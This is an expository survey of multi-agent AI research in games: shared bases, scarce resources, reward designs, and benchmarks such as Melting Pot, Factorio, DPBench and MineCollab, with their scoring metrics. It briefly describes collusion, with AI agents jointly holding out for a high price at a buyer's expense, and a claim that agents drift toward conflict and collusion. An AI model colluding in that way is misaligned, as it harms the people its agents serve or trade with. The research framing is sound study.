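# AI agents that share a base or compete for scarce resources in games: coordination, cooperation and conflict

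## What agents share, what they contest, and three ways it can go wrong

In a multi-agent game, several AI agents act in the same world at the same time. Each agent is a program that observes part of the game and chooses actions to pursue a goal. In some games the agents share a base, meaning stores, machines, buildings and space that several agents use and can change. In others they draw on a resource too scarce to meet all their needs, such as a seam of ore or a field of berries. Researchers build these games to find out when agents coordinate, cooperate or fight.

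The interest is partly practical. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact with one another. Games make these interactions easy to study because the designer knows the rules, can replay the same day many times and can swap one player for another. An early example is Melting Pot, a suite of more than 80 test scenarios for two to sixteen players, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021). It builds on the observation that one agent's behaviour is part of another agent's environment, so an agent faces a new task when the other players change, even if the map stays the same.

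### The game in words and symbols

Much of this research uses a mathematical model called the partially observable Markov game. The version that Leibo and colleagues use has $N$ players and a set $S$ of states. A state describes the whole world at one moment, including where each block lies, what each chest holds and where the agents stand. Player $i$ sees only its own view of state $s$, given by an observation function $O(s, i)$. That view might cover just the few squares around the player, so an agent on one side of a hill may know nothing of an agent on the other side.

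Each player $i$ then picks an action $a_i$, such as stepping, digging or placing a block, and these actions together form the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$. A transition function $T(s, a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state $s$ and the joint action. For example, if two agents strike the same block at the same instant, the rules may award the ore to either at random. After the transition, each player $i$ receives a reward $R(s, a, i)$, a number that can differ between players.

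An agent's policy is its rule for acting. It takes the agent's history of observations and actions and yields probabilities over the next action. Researchers judge a policy by its return, the total reward that the agent collects in one play of the game. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) gives the form that a learning agent tries to maximise:

$$R_i(\vec{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_i(\vec{a}_t, s_t)\right]$$

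Here $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The arrowed $\vec{\pi}$ stands for the policies of all the players, so an agent's return can collapse even if its own policy has not changed.

The definition allows any relation between players' rewards, as *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) points out, so the same model covers both teammates and enemies.

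### How an agent comes to act in it

A reinforcement-learning agent starts from random settings and acts more or less at random, and training strengthens whatever behaviour preceded reward. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such an agent does not know what its observations mean, what its actions do, or that some of the moving shapes around it are pursuing goals of their own. Behaviour that never occurs by chance never earns a reward, and any particular long sequence of actions almost never occurs by chance. With six actions to choose from, a purely random agent produces a given sequence of ten about once in 60 million tries.

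This matters for cooperation, which usually requires two agents to each carry out a sequence of actions at the same time. In the bartering study, agents that could drop an item or hand it over did not learn to trade, because an agent gains nothing by giving until the other has learned to give back. When the environment swapped the goods in a single step, once both sides had agreed, the agents learned to trade consistently. The result is from 2022 and concerns agents that began with no knowledge, but it is a reason for caution when reading results from games, because whether agents cooperate can depend on which actions the designer gave them.

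Another way to build an agent for the same game is to use a language model. The model reads and writes text, so it needs a harness, the software that turns game states into text, stores the model's notes and carries out its chosen actions. Hammond and colleagues built a small driving example in which one model described pictures of a road and two others used the descriptions to choose what their cars should do. Formally, the model and its harness together make up the policy. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, note that the effective action space of such an agent is every text it might produce, and they describe one framework in which the strategies are the prompts that steer the model's reasoning. They also survey systems that train language models through self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself, so the two approaches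 have begun to merge.

Unlike the untrained learner, a language model starts the game with knowledge of mines, walls and business partners from its training text. However, its only information about the game in progress is the text the harness provides. If that text never mentions a second agent, the model can only infer its presence from the traces that agent leaves.

### Four kinds of resource

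The resources on the map also shape how the agents treat one another. Johanson and colleagues use a scheme from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, which sorts resources by whether one agent's use leaves less for the others and whether it is feasible to keep the others out.

| | Keeping others out is feasible | Keeping others out is not feasible |
|---|---|---|
| **Use leaves less for others** | Private good: a locked chest | Common-pool resource: an ore patch, a regrowing orchard |
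| **Use leaves as much for others** | Club good: a lookout tower with a locked door | Public good: a defensive wall |

The wall protects every agent behind it, including any that did not help build it. An agent that benefits from a public good like this while leaving the work to others is free-riding. The ore patch and the orchard share a cell, but holding back has a different effect in each. Ore does not grow back, so leaving some in the ground only delays the contest over who gets it. An orchard can keep producing fruit if some agents limit how much they pick. In Commons Harvest, one of the Melting Pot worlds, apples stop regrowing once the agents have stripped a patch bare.

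The boundaries between these types of goods are not sharp, because excludability and subtractability are matters of degree and depend on the technology and institutions at hand, as *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020) recounts. In a game, removing the lock from a chest turns its contents into a common pool, and adding a gate to a wall and giving some agents the key turns safety into a club good. Melting Pot has a version of Commons Harvest in which the apples grow in rooms that a single player can defend, which removes much of the risk that others will overharvest. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, had already used learning agents to study how exclusion affects sustainability and inequality.

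A shared base contains several of these kinds of resource at once. Its wall is a public good and its open ore store is a common pool. The smelter takes one load at a time, so it is unavailable to others only while somebody is using it. The locked chests belong to their owners. An agent can therefore treat one part of the base well and another badly. Melting Pot's Clean Up world is a smaller example. Berries grow there only if somebody cleans the river, so the agents compete for the berries and depend on the cleaning.

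Remedies for one kind of problem do not carry over to the next. Johanson and colleagues report a 2018 experiment in which some agents disliked having less than their neighbours and punished the greediest. This led to cooperation in Commons Harvest but failed in Clean Up. According to Johanson and colleagues, punishment can teach an agent to stop taking, but it does not direct the agent to go and clean the river.

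### One ore patch, three ways to pay

The problem depends on the reward function as well as the resource. Suppose agents A and B have one day to dig at a patch that holds 10 ore. The designer can reward each agent for the team's total, for its own ore, or for its lead over the other. The figures below are invented, and each cell gives A's reward first and B's second.

| What happens | Ore dug | Team's total | Own ore | Lead |
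|---|---|---|---|---|
| They dig from opposite ends | 5, 5 | 10, 10 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| They dig from the same end and block each other | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A fences the patch, then digs alone | 6, 0 | 6, 6 | 6, 0 | 6, −6 |
| A spends most of the day breaking B's tools | 3, 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, −3 |

Rewarding agents for the team's total creates a common-interest game, in which all agents rank the outcomes the same way. A has no reason to build a fence, and the only danger is that the two get in each other's way. Rewarding each agent for its own ore creates a mixed-motive game. Both prefer working at opposite ends to colliding, but A does even better by fencing B out. Rewarding each agent for its lead over the other creates a zero-sum game, in which one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss. A then benefits even from breaking tools, although it loses two ore by doing so, and the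 collision doesn't affect the scores, although it wastes six ore.

Hao and colleagues write mixed motives as a weighted sum, $u_i = \alpha_i v_i^{\text{self}} + (1 - \alpha_i) v^{\text{col}}$, where $v_i^{\text{self}}$ is the agent's private payoff, $v^{\text{col}}$ is the whole team's payoff and $\alpha_i$, between 0 and 1, is the degree of self-interest. For A at the ore patch, this reduces to its own ore plus $(1 - \alpha)$ times B's ore. Digging from opposite ends is then worth $5 + 5(1 - \alpha)$ and fencing is worth 6, so A builds the fence only if $\alpha$ exceeds 0.8, and a fairly selfish agent would still share. The formula cannot represent the zero-sum case, in which A is rewarded for its lead over B, because that would need a weight of −1 on B's ore. With that weight, A gains whenever B loses ore.

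Hammond and colleagues say that agents have a common interest only if they have identical preferences over outcomes, as when two teammates win a prize together or not at all. Two agents that each want the ore for themselves have no common interest, even though their wishes are symmetric. Having a common interest also does not make learning easy. In zero-sum games, an opponent keeps exploiting an agent's weaknesses, which forces it to improve. But partners who have learned to suit each other overfit to each other's quirks and lose the incentive to explore, as Johanson and colleagues explain.

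### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in February 2025, Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same objective. Because they agree on the best outcome, the shortfall is easy to measure. With team pay, the collision at the ore patch yields 4 out of a possible 10. The driving example tested this kind of failure. Researchers trained one model on the American practice of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, which was old even then, and the researchers deliberately gave them conflicting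 habits. The result shows that a shared goal is not enough to ensure coordination, but it is weak evidence of how often current models would fail.

Conflict, in their usage, is any outcome of a mixed-motive game that is not on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which no agent can gain without another losing. The fence counts as conflict because it leaves A with 6 ore and B with none, while 4 ore stay in the ground that B could have had without A losing any. If A takes all 10 ore and B gets none, the outcome is on the frontier and does not count. The definition covers waste but not unfairness, so a benchmark that uses it can report little conflict even when the outcomes are unfair.

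Collusion is cooperation that someone has good reason to oppose. If A and B both hold out for a high price when selling ore to a builder, they cooperate at the builder's expense. Classic definitions stress secrecy and often rule-breaking. Hammond and colleagues use a looser definition because it may be hard to ascribe intent to a simple pricing program, and because agents with the same goal can also work together in ways their owners would reject.

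The sorting is meant to guide the choice of remedy. When agents have identical goals and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the rest can fit in, since none of them gains by lying. Talk is less useful in the fence example, because A might promise to share and then build the fence. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats miscoordination as a "proper failure" that can be repaired technically, through shared standards and better error handling, but treats conflict and collusion as direct consequences of agents maximising their utility. It argues that under certain conditions agents will inevitably drift towards conflict and collusion, whatever their safety training. This is plausible for a learner rewarded in training only for its own ore, but less clear for a language-model agent, whose behaviour also depends on its prompt and on habits from training unrelated to the game.

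### Two agents that did not know of each other

Suppose A builds a smelter on flat ground beside the ore patch. B works on the far side of the hill and has no information about other agents in its harness. B finds blocks that it did not place and clears them to lay a track. A returns, finds the track where its smelter stood, and tears it up. By evening each has 1 ore instead of the 5 it could have had. Agents that share a server could come to fight over it in much the same way.

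If the agents are rewarded as a team, this is miscoordination. If each is rewarded for its own ore, the same events are conflict, because both agents could have done better and their goals differed. If each is rewarded for its lead over the other, both score 0, as they would on a peaceful day, and the case falls outside the scheme, since Hammond and colleagues leave out zero-sum games in which someone hopes for cooperation. The label therefore depends on how the agents are rewarded and doesn't explain why the smelter came down.

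It seems odd to speak of conflict when neither agent knew it had an opponent. Hammond and colleagues partly address this by listing private information as a separate risk factor, which can produce miscoordination among agents that share a goal and conflict among agents whose goals differ. They also grant that some failures come from incompetence rather than from any agent's objectives. Another paper with the main title *Institutional AI* (2026), on collusion in simulated markets, presents this incentive-based scheme alongside one that Cemri and colleagues (2025) built from records of what agents did. They annotated more than 1,600 recorded runs and identified fourteen failure modes, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of finished work. The smelter case would probably fall under one of the first two, however the agents were rewarded.

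Choosing a remedy requires knowing both the agents' goals and the cause of the conflict. To separate the two, a researcher can tell each agent about the other and replay the day. This should end the conflict if the agents share a reward, but it might not if each is rewarded for its own ore. The feud hurts both agents, so each now has a reason to stop, but A has also learned that it has a rival, and it gets 6 ore by fencing B out compared with 5 by sharing. A might then continue deliberately a conflict that began by accident. The replay is simple with a language-model agent, because the researcher only has to add a line to the harness's text. With a reinforcement-learning agent, the researcher has to put B into A's field of view and train again, and A must still learn that B is more than part of the environment.

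## How cooperative and competitive benchmarks are built and scored

A researcher who replays the smelter day gets an ore count for each agent. A's count depends heavily on where B laid its track, so it doesn't measure A's performance alone. The sum of the counts measures how well the pair did, but it doesn't show which agent caused the trouble. To assess A itself, the researcher has to run the day with several different partners and report how A does with each. Benchmarks report different scores from among these, so two of them can rank the same agents in opposite orders even if neither contains a mistake.

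### Worlds, players and rewards

A benchmark combines a world, a set of players, a rule for rewarding them and a way of scoring the outcome. One world can supply both cooperative and competitive tasks, depending on how the designer rewards the agents. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) presents Craftax-MA, a world of mining, crafting and combat in which the designer can reward each agent for its own achievements or every agent for everybody's. Teamwork is optional in Craftax-MA because a single human player can finish the original Craftax game. The paper also presents Craftax-Coop, which makes teamwork necessary by giving agents three fixed roles. Only the Miner can make pickaxes, only the Forager can collect food and water, and only the Warrior can make a stone sword, for which it must ask the Miner for stone.

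Several other benchmarks are based on Melting Pot. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 worlds and 250 test scenarios and allowed players to have different roles. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt some of Melting Pot's social dilemmas as nine environments that train agents at least 50 times faster. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) turned the polluted river and the apple orchard into tests for language models, with rules that the agents have to discover. On the river map, an agent must find out which ordered pairs of tools clean which waste, and there are 57,657,600 possible sets of recipes. The agents play five trials on the same map, so they can use what they learn in one trial in the next.

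Researchers use Factorio, a game about mines, conveyor belts and assembly machines, to study construction on a shared site. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) connects the game to language models that act by writing short Python programs. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) adapts a much smaller problem that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra formulated in 1965. In it, philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat.

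The table also includes Overcooked, GovSim and two strategy games. Overcooked is a kitchen game that inspired Melting Pot's cooking worlds. GovSim is a 2024 simulation in which language-model agents draw on a common resource.

| Benchmark | What is shared | What is scarce | Who plays | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot | River, orchard, kitchen or territory | Berries, apples, ground | Trained agents with unfamiliar bots | Average return of the tested agents |
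| SocialJax | River, orchard or mine | Apples, ore, coins | Trained agents | Return, plus one behaviour count per world |
| OpenSocialJax | River or orchard | Apples | Five language-model agents | Return, Gini, effective cleaners, orchard lifetime |
| Overcooked | Kitchen | Pots, counters, time | Usually two cooks | Dishes delivered |
| Multi-agent Craftax | World, sometimes reward | Food, water, ore | Trained agents, three in Craftax-Coop | Share of the maximum reward |
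| Factorio Learning Environment | Map and factory | Machines and ore close at hand | One or more language-model agents | Value produced, milestones, items per minute |
| GovSim | A regrowing stock | The same stock | Language-model agents | How long the stock lasts |
| DPBench | Table and forks | Forks | Five or ten language-model agents | Deadlock rate, meals per step, fairness |
| StarCraft II | Only the map | Minerals, gas, ground | Opposing players or teams | Win rate, rating |
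| Diplomacy | Map, temporary alliances | Supply centres | Seven players | Wins, share of centres |

Small design rules limit what a score can show. The Factorio Learning Environment's *Multi-Agent Factorio* (May 2025) lets several agents play in one Factorio world, but they take turns to plan and act, so two agents can never reach for the same machine at the same instant. They can still spoil each other's work, as the developers observed. In DPBench, two agents playing philosophers can reach for the same fork at once, and the one with the lower number gets it. An uneven distribution of meals may therefore come from this numbering as well as from the agents' behavior.

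Designers who want a social dilemma also have to check that their environment creates one. For SocialJax, Guo and colleagues used Schelling diagrams, which plot the average return of a cooperating agent and of a selfish one against the number of other agents that cooperate. In a dilemma, agents do better if all cooperate than if none does, but a selfish agent gets a higher return than a cooperating one for at least some numbers of other cooperators.

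### Output, equality and effort

Let $R_i$ be agent $i$'s return and $N$ the number of agents. The group's total return is $\sum_i R_i$, and dividing it by $N$ gives the per-capita return. Suppose the five agents in one team earn 10 each, while those in another earn 30, 10, 5, 5 and 0. Both totals are 50, so neither figure separates the teams. The Gini coefficient does, because it compares every agent's return with every other agent's:

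$$G = \frac{1}{2NT}\sum_{i,\,j} |R_i - R_j|$$

Here $T$ is the group's total return, and the sum counts each pair of agents twice. For the equal team, every difference is 0, so $G = 0$. For the other team, the differences add up to 260 and the denominator is $2 \times 5 \times 50 = 500$, so $G = 0.52$.

Some benchmarks report equality as $1 - G$, where $G$ is the Gini coefficient. Leibo and colleagues describe this measure as 0 when a single player earns everything, but their formula gives $1/N$ in that case, which is 0.2 for five players and 0.1 for ten. Comparisons between groups of different sizes have to allow for this. Negative returns can also push the coefficient outside its normal range, so Leibo and colleagues count them as zero. When the agents earn very little, a single apple can change the result greatly.

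Researchers can also measure how evenly a group divides its work. If $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of all the work done, the effective number of contributors is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^2}$$

The squares of five equal shares of 0.2 add up to 0.2, so the effective number is $1/0.2 = 5$. If the unequal team's figures were amounts of work, the shares would be 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, their squares would add up to 0.42, and the effective number would be about 2.4.

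In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues apply this measure to river cleaning. It ignores the amount of work, so five agents score 5 whether they clear one tile each or a hundred each. They therefore also report total cleaning, to tell efficient specialisation from free-riding. The published definition counts tiles cleared, but dark waste must be lightened twice before an agent can clear it. If only the last step counts, an agent that spends the whole trial lightening waste for others is scored as idle.

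For a resource that can run out, the natural measure is its lifetime. With $x_t$ apples on the map at step $t$, the lifetime is

$$L = \min\{t : x_t = 0\}$$

or the length of the trial if apples remain at the end. An orchard that would have died one step after the trial gets the same score as one that would have lasted for ever. A long lifetime is not a success in itself either. In OpenSocialJax, uneaten apples rot and grow back, so a team that never picked anything would have a perfect lifetime and a return of zero.

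Returns also don't show how the agents earned them. SocialJax therefore counts one behaviour in each world, such as river tiles cleaned, apples left unpicked, or gold mined (gold takes several agents to mine, but iron doesn't). These counts help explain returns but are poor substitutes for them. Al Omari and colleagues compared three training methods in Craftax-Coop, and the one whose agents traded most finished with the lowest return, although the differences were small.

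Factorio has no highest possible score. Its production score adds up the value of everything the factory makes, with higher prices for items that need longer production chains. Milestones count how many different kinds of item have been made. Separate laboratory tasks set a target, such as 16 circuits in a 60-second test. Hopkins and colleagues run the test after every step and count the task as solved if the factory passes once, so an agent can break a working factory afterwards and still succeed. The production score covers the whole factory, so when several agents share the site, it cannot show which of them built the part that works.

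DPBench measures throughput as the group's meals per time step. It records a deadlock when every fork is held and no philosopher holds two. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also count an episode as a deadlock if time runs out before every philosopher has eaten enough, so the deadlock rate includes episodes where agents were only slow or hesitant as well as true standstills.

### Scores against an opponent

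Totals are useless in a zero-sum game, where they are always zero. The usual measure there is the win rate, the number of wins plus half the draws, divided by the number of games. A win rate depends on the opposition, and Elo ratings, which come from chess, are an attempt to correct for that. If A and B have ratings $E_A$ and $E_B$, the formula predicts that A will score

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

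per game on average. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76. After a game in which A actually scores $S_A$ (1, ½ or 0), its rating changes by $K(S_A - p_A)$, where $K$ sets the size of the steps. With $K = 20$, a favourite with that lead loses about 15 points for a defeat and gains about 5 for a win.

Elo assumes strength lies on a single scale. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, all three end up with roughly the same rating, and the formula predicts even odds for games whose result is certain. This can happen in Melting Pot, which includes worlds built on rock-paper-scissors. Leibo and colleagues calculated Elo separately for competitive worlds and for the rest, and cautioned that ranking agents by skill is complicated.

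### Testing agents with partners they have not met

Agents that train together can overfit to one another, and testing them only as a group will not show how much. Melting Pot separates the physical environment, called the substrate, from the players in it. The agents being tested, called the focal population, have unlimited access to the substrate during training. In the test, learning stops, and a background population of bots that the agents did not encounter in training fills some of the player slots.

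Let $c_i = 1$ if a focal agent sits in seat $i$ and $c_i = 0$ if a bot does, and let $m$ be the number of focal seats. The policy in each focal seat comes at random from the focal population $f$, and the policy in each other seat from the background population $g$. The score is the focal per-capita return:

$$\bar{R}(f \mid c, g) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N)\right]$$

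The average excludes the bots' returns, which affect the focal agents' decisions at most indirectly. Researchers can report the bots' returns separately to see whether the focal agents did well at the bots' expense.

In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the focal agents. In one berry world, four focal agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that plant green ones. Berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour, so the visitors do best by planting green too. In resident mode, the focal agents are in the majority, and the test measures whether their conventions survive when a few unfamiliar bots join. A universalisation test has no bots and fills every player slot with copies of one policy. A freeloader that does well among agents that clean the river does badly in this test, because no one cleans it.

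To make a bot, the designers reward it for a specific behaviour, and they can then chain several behaviours with a simple script. One bot in Clean Up, for instance, cleans only if others are cleaning. The designers watch each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and reject those that do not behave as intended.

The protocol has a drawback for research on shared bases. Because it draws each focal agent independently, a pair that has learned to work as one miner and one builder may enter the test as two miners. Leibo and colleagues chose this deliberately because they wanted generalists that can divide the work on the spot. The roles in *Melting Pot 2.0* reduce this problem, but only where the designer has defined them in advance.

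A cross-play matrix gives a more detailed picture for a small number of agents. Its rows and columns list agents that trained separately, and each cell holds the return of one pairing. The figures here are invented team scores for three cooks:

| | Cook 1 | Cook 2 | Cook 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cook 1** | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| **Cook 2** | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| **Cook 3** | 7 | 2 | 8 |

The self-play scores on the diagonal average 9.3, and the cross-play scores in the other cells average 3.3. Cook 3 scores lowest with a copy of itself but highest with the other cooks, at 4.5 on average. If the partners have separate rewards, each cell needs two numbers.

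The number of possible teams grows quickly with the number of seats. Eight models can fill the five seats of OpenSocialJax in 792 combinations, ignoring seat order. Guo and colleagues ran nine of these: eight homogeneous teams and one team of five different models. The mixed team's results indicate how each model fares with those four partners, but another mixture could produce different results.

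### Random, greedy and solo baselines

A raw score, such as 40 apples, is hard to interpret without knowing what a simple player would have earned. Melting Pot therefore rescales each return $R$ to $(R - R_{\min})/(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$, where $R_{\min}$ usually comes from an agent that acts at random and $R_{\max}$ from an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on the test scenario. Both limits can mislead. In the Coins world, random play earns a large negative return. If it earned −100 and the best agent earned 2, an agent that earned 0 would get a rescaled score of 0.98. Agapiou and colleagues report that trained agents look strong in Coins for this reason, although none had learned to cooperate. In scenarios that reward cooperation, exploiters can be too selfish to set a useful upper limit.

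Scoring a random agent can also reveal a failure that the ranking alone would not show. In one cooking scenario, the random agent outscored every trained agent because it stayed out of the competent bots' way while the trained agents interfered with them. The results are from 2022 and cover agents that began with no knowledge, but the comparison is just as useful for a language model.

In an orchard, a greedy script is a harder baseline than random movement, which almost any purposeful agent will beat. OpenSocialJax includes a greedy script that eats apples as soon as possible. Only a clear lead over this script suggests that an agent gains from holding back or from choosing its apples well.

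The solo baseline puts one agent in the world alone. At the ore patch, the two agents that collided dug 4 ore between them, while A dug 6 by itself even after building a fence. The second agent made the result worse, which a comparison with random play would not have shown. In a commons, a solo run also helps researchers tell incompetence from rivalry, because an agent that strips an orchard bare when alone has a problem that better cooperation will not fix. If one agent can harvest everything the orchard yields, its return is a solo ceiling, a total that no larger team can exceed.

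A comparison between a team and a lone agent should distinguish average return from total return. Al Omari and colleagues compared the average return per agent in Craftax-MA with that of a single agent in the original game, and increased the number of creatures along with the number of agents. A team can average less than the solo score and still achieve more in total. If one agent earns 20 alone and four earn 15 each, the average is lower but the total is three times as high. Four language-model agents also make about four times as many model calls as one, so a careful study would give the lone agent as many calls as the team, as well as the same time.

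### What three runs can establish

Many of these experiments rest on very few runs. Al Omari and colleagues, Agapiou and colleagues and, in OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues all used three runs per condition. A 95% confidence interval for the mean of $n$ runs is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $t_{n-1}$ is a multiplier that grows as $n$ shrinks. For large $n$ it is about 1.96, but for three runs it is 4.30. If a team earns 20, 26 and 32, the mean is 26 and the interval runs from about 11 to 41. Graphs often show a band of one standard error, $s/\sqrt{n}$, on either side of the mean. With three runs, such a band contains the true mean only about 58% of the time, assuming normally distributed results.

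Three runs with five agents and five trials each give 75 observations, but these are not independent. The agents affect one another, and in OpenSocialJax all five trials of a run take place on the same map with the same hidden rules. Playing every model on the same three maps lets researchers compare models map by map, but the sample is still three maps.

Estimating a rate precisely also takes many episodes. Hasan and BusiReddyGari recorded deadlocks in 5 of 20 episodes (25%) for one model, with a confidence interval of 11% to 47%, which overlaps the interval for random play. With the same rate over 200 episodes, the interval would have been about 20% to 31%.

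### The model or its harness?

A language-model agent's policy includes its harness, so a benchmark score arguably measures the programmer's prompt and tools as much as the model.

There is strong evidence that scores depend on the test setup as well as the model. In the Factorio release of May 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 21.9% of the laboratory tasks with the basic harness and 28.1% with one that let it undo failed programs and try again. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 29.1%, so changing the harness raised the score nearly as much as changing the model. In DPBench, a short instruction about the order in which to pick up forks eliminated one model's frequent deadlocks. Rankings of trained agents can also depend on implementation details. V-MPO, a training algorithm, came first in the original Melting Pot experiments but fell behind a simpler method in 2022. Agapiou and colleagues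 think the most likely reason is that they had added to the simpler method a reward-rescaling component that V-MPO already had.

Using one harness for all models, as OpenSocialJax does, removes some of the problem, since differences between models can no longer come from different prompts. But the harness may still suit one model better than another, and its wording affects how all of them behave. Agents in OpenSocialJax read in the orchard prompt that a patch eaten bare will never recover during the trial, and that only their own points count for them. If they still strip the orchard, ignorance of regrowth is a poor explanation. A second prompt without the reminder about their own points could test whether they would strip it anyway.

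Publishing the prompts, as Guo and colleagues do, lets others run that kind of test. Researchers should also report how often the harness cannot use a model's reply. In OpenSocialJax, an invalid reply leaves the agent standing still for a step. In an orchard, where waiting lets apples grow back, formatting errors could therefore be mistaken for restraint.

The most direct way to check whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the harnesses is to run several models with several harnesses. If the models rank in the same order under every harness, the difference probably lies in the models. If the order changes, the scores reflect the combination of model and harness, which may still be the right thing to measure for someone who plans to deploy that combination. In their main prompt experiment, Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried five prompts on a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This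 shows that the prompt can decide the outcome, but not whether their ranking of models would hold under a different prompt.

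## Working from one base: division of labour and interference

An agent that works alone can look at a site, plan what to build, and find the site mostly unchanged when it starts work. On a shared base, other agents keep digging and building while it plans, so its plan may be out of date by the time it acts. Selfishness and poor play can make this worse, but even two agents with the same goal and correct plans can get in each other's way.

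### Two sound plans for one belt

Suppose a conveyor belt carries 60 ore a minute. Agent A wants to add a line of furnaces that needs 40. It checks the belt, finds that nobody is drawing from it, and starts building. Agent B checks the belt a minute later, before A has connected its furnaces, and makes the same plan. Together, the two lines need 80 ore a minute. If a splitter divides the ore evenly, each line gets 30 and runs at 75% of its capacity.

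Let $C$ be the belt's capacity, $f$ the flow that existing lines take from it and $d$ the flow that a new line needs. Each agent checked that

$$d \le C - f$$

and with $f = 0$ this was true both times, since 40 is less than 60. Each plan was sound alone. The check went wrong because $f$ covers only what the lines are taking now and leaves out what other agents are about to take.

The fault is harder to trace if the lines sit in sequence along the belt. The upstream line takes its full 40 and leaves 20 for the downstream line, which runs at half capacity. If B builds upstream of A, A's furnaces slow down even though A has changed nothing, and A may waste time looking for a mistake in its own work.

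A reservation would have prevented this. Before building, A enters its 40 ore a minute on a list that both agents can read. B then has to check

$$d \le C - \sum_j r_j$$

where $r_j$ is the flow that agent $j$ has reserved, whether or not its line is running yet. Only 20 remains, so B learns before placing a single furnace that it needs a second belt or a line half the size. The reservation adds no ore to the first belt. It helps because B can now lay a second belt, which lets the team process 80 ore a minute if the mine can supply it.

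The list works only if an agent can read it and write its entry in a single step. Otherwise both agents can read an empty list before either writes to it. Reservations also need to expire, because an agent that reserves 40 ore and then dies or changes its plan would block most of the belt permanently.

Alternatively, the team can give the belt an owner that approves every new connection. The owner receives both requests, sees that they total 80, and lays a second belt before approving them. It may also notice problems that a list of flows would not show, such as one line cutting off the path to another. But everyone has to wait for the owner, and if it makes a bad decision, the whole team suffers.

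### Turns and messages in Factorio

Release 0.2 of the Factorio Learning Environment, from May 2025, lets agents make such arrangements. An agent can message the whole team or one peer, and a task's designer can give each agent separate instructions. The developers made the agents take turns to minimise coordination problems, but found that they still struggled to account for one another's actions and made new kinds of error that could be hard to recover from.

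The belt example suggests that taking turns protects a plan only if the agent can finish it in one turn. In the first turn, A finds the belt free and builds its furnaces. In the second, B also finds the belt free, because A has not connected anything yet, and builds its own. Each then uses its next turn to connect its line, so their plans overlap even though they never act at the same time.

The developers also describe a problem that affects lone agents. A program that crashes midway leaves the factory half changed, and the agent may spend many steps on repairs without getting closer to its goal. Their remedy is to restore the game to its state before the faulty program ran and let the agent try again. On a shared base this is safe only if nobody else has acted in the meantime, because restoring the game would also erase teammates' work. Turn-taking makes the remedy possible, but agents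 that act simultaneously would need a way to undo one agent's changes and keep the rest.

The developers do not report how many errors occurred between agents, and their table of scores covers only agents playing alone. The scores that Hopkins and colleagues published with release 0.3 for the strongest models of September 2025 also cover only agents playing alone. Neither set shows whether a second agent raises or lowers a factory's output.

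### Teams of two to five in Minecraft

More team results come from Minecraft, a game of mining, crafting and building with blocks. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) introduced MineCollab, a benchmark for teams of two to five language-model agents. In cooking tasks, the team gathers ingredients and prepares a set of dishes. In crafting tasks, each agent starts with some of the materials and may lack the recipe. In construction tasks, two agents work from a blueprint, and neither has all the materials and tools. The harness gives agents 47 ready-made commands, such as one for handing an item to a named player, so that they rarely fail just because they can't write working code.

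| Model | Crafting | Cooking | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The crafting and cooking figures are the share of tasks completed, and the construction figure measures how closely the building matched the blueprint. All these models are now out of date, so the effect of team size matters more than their scores. In cooking and crafting, success fell from as much as 90% with two agents to less than 30% with five, although the work per agent stayed the same or shrank. White and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to agents not telling each other what they already had and getting in each other's way. For example, a team making four dishes must avoid cooking the same rabbit stew twice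 and cannot use one furnace for everything at once.

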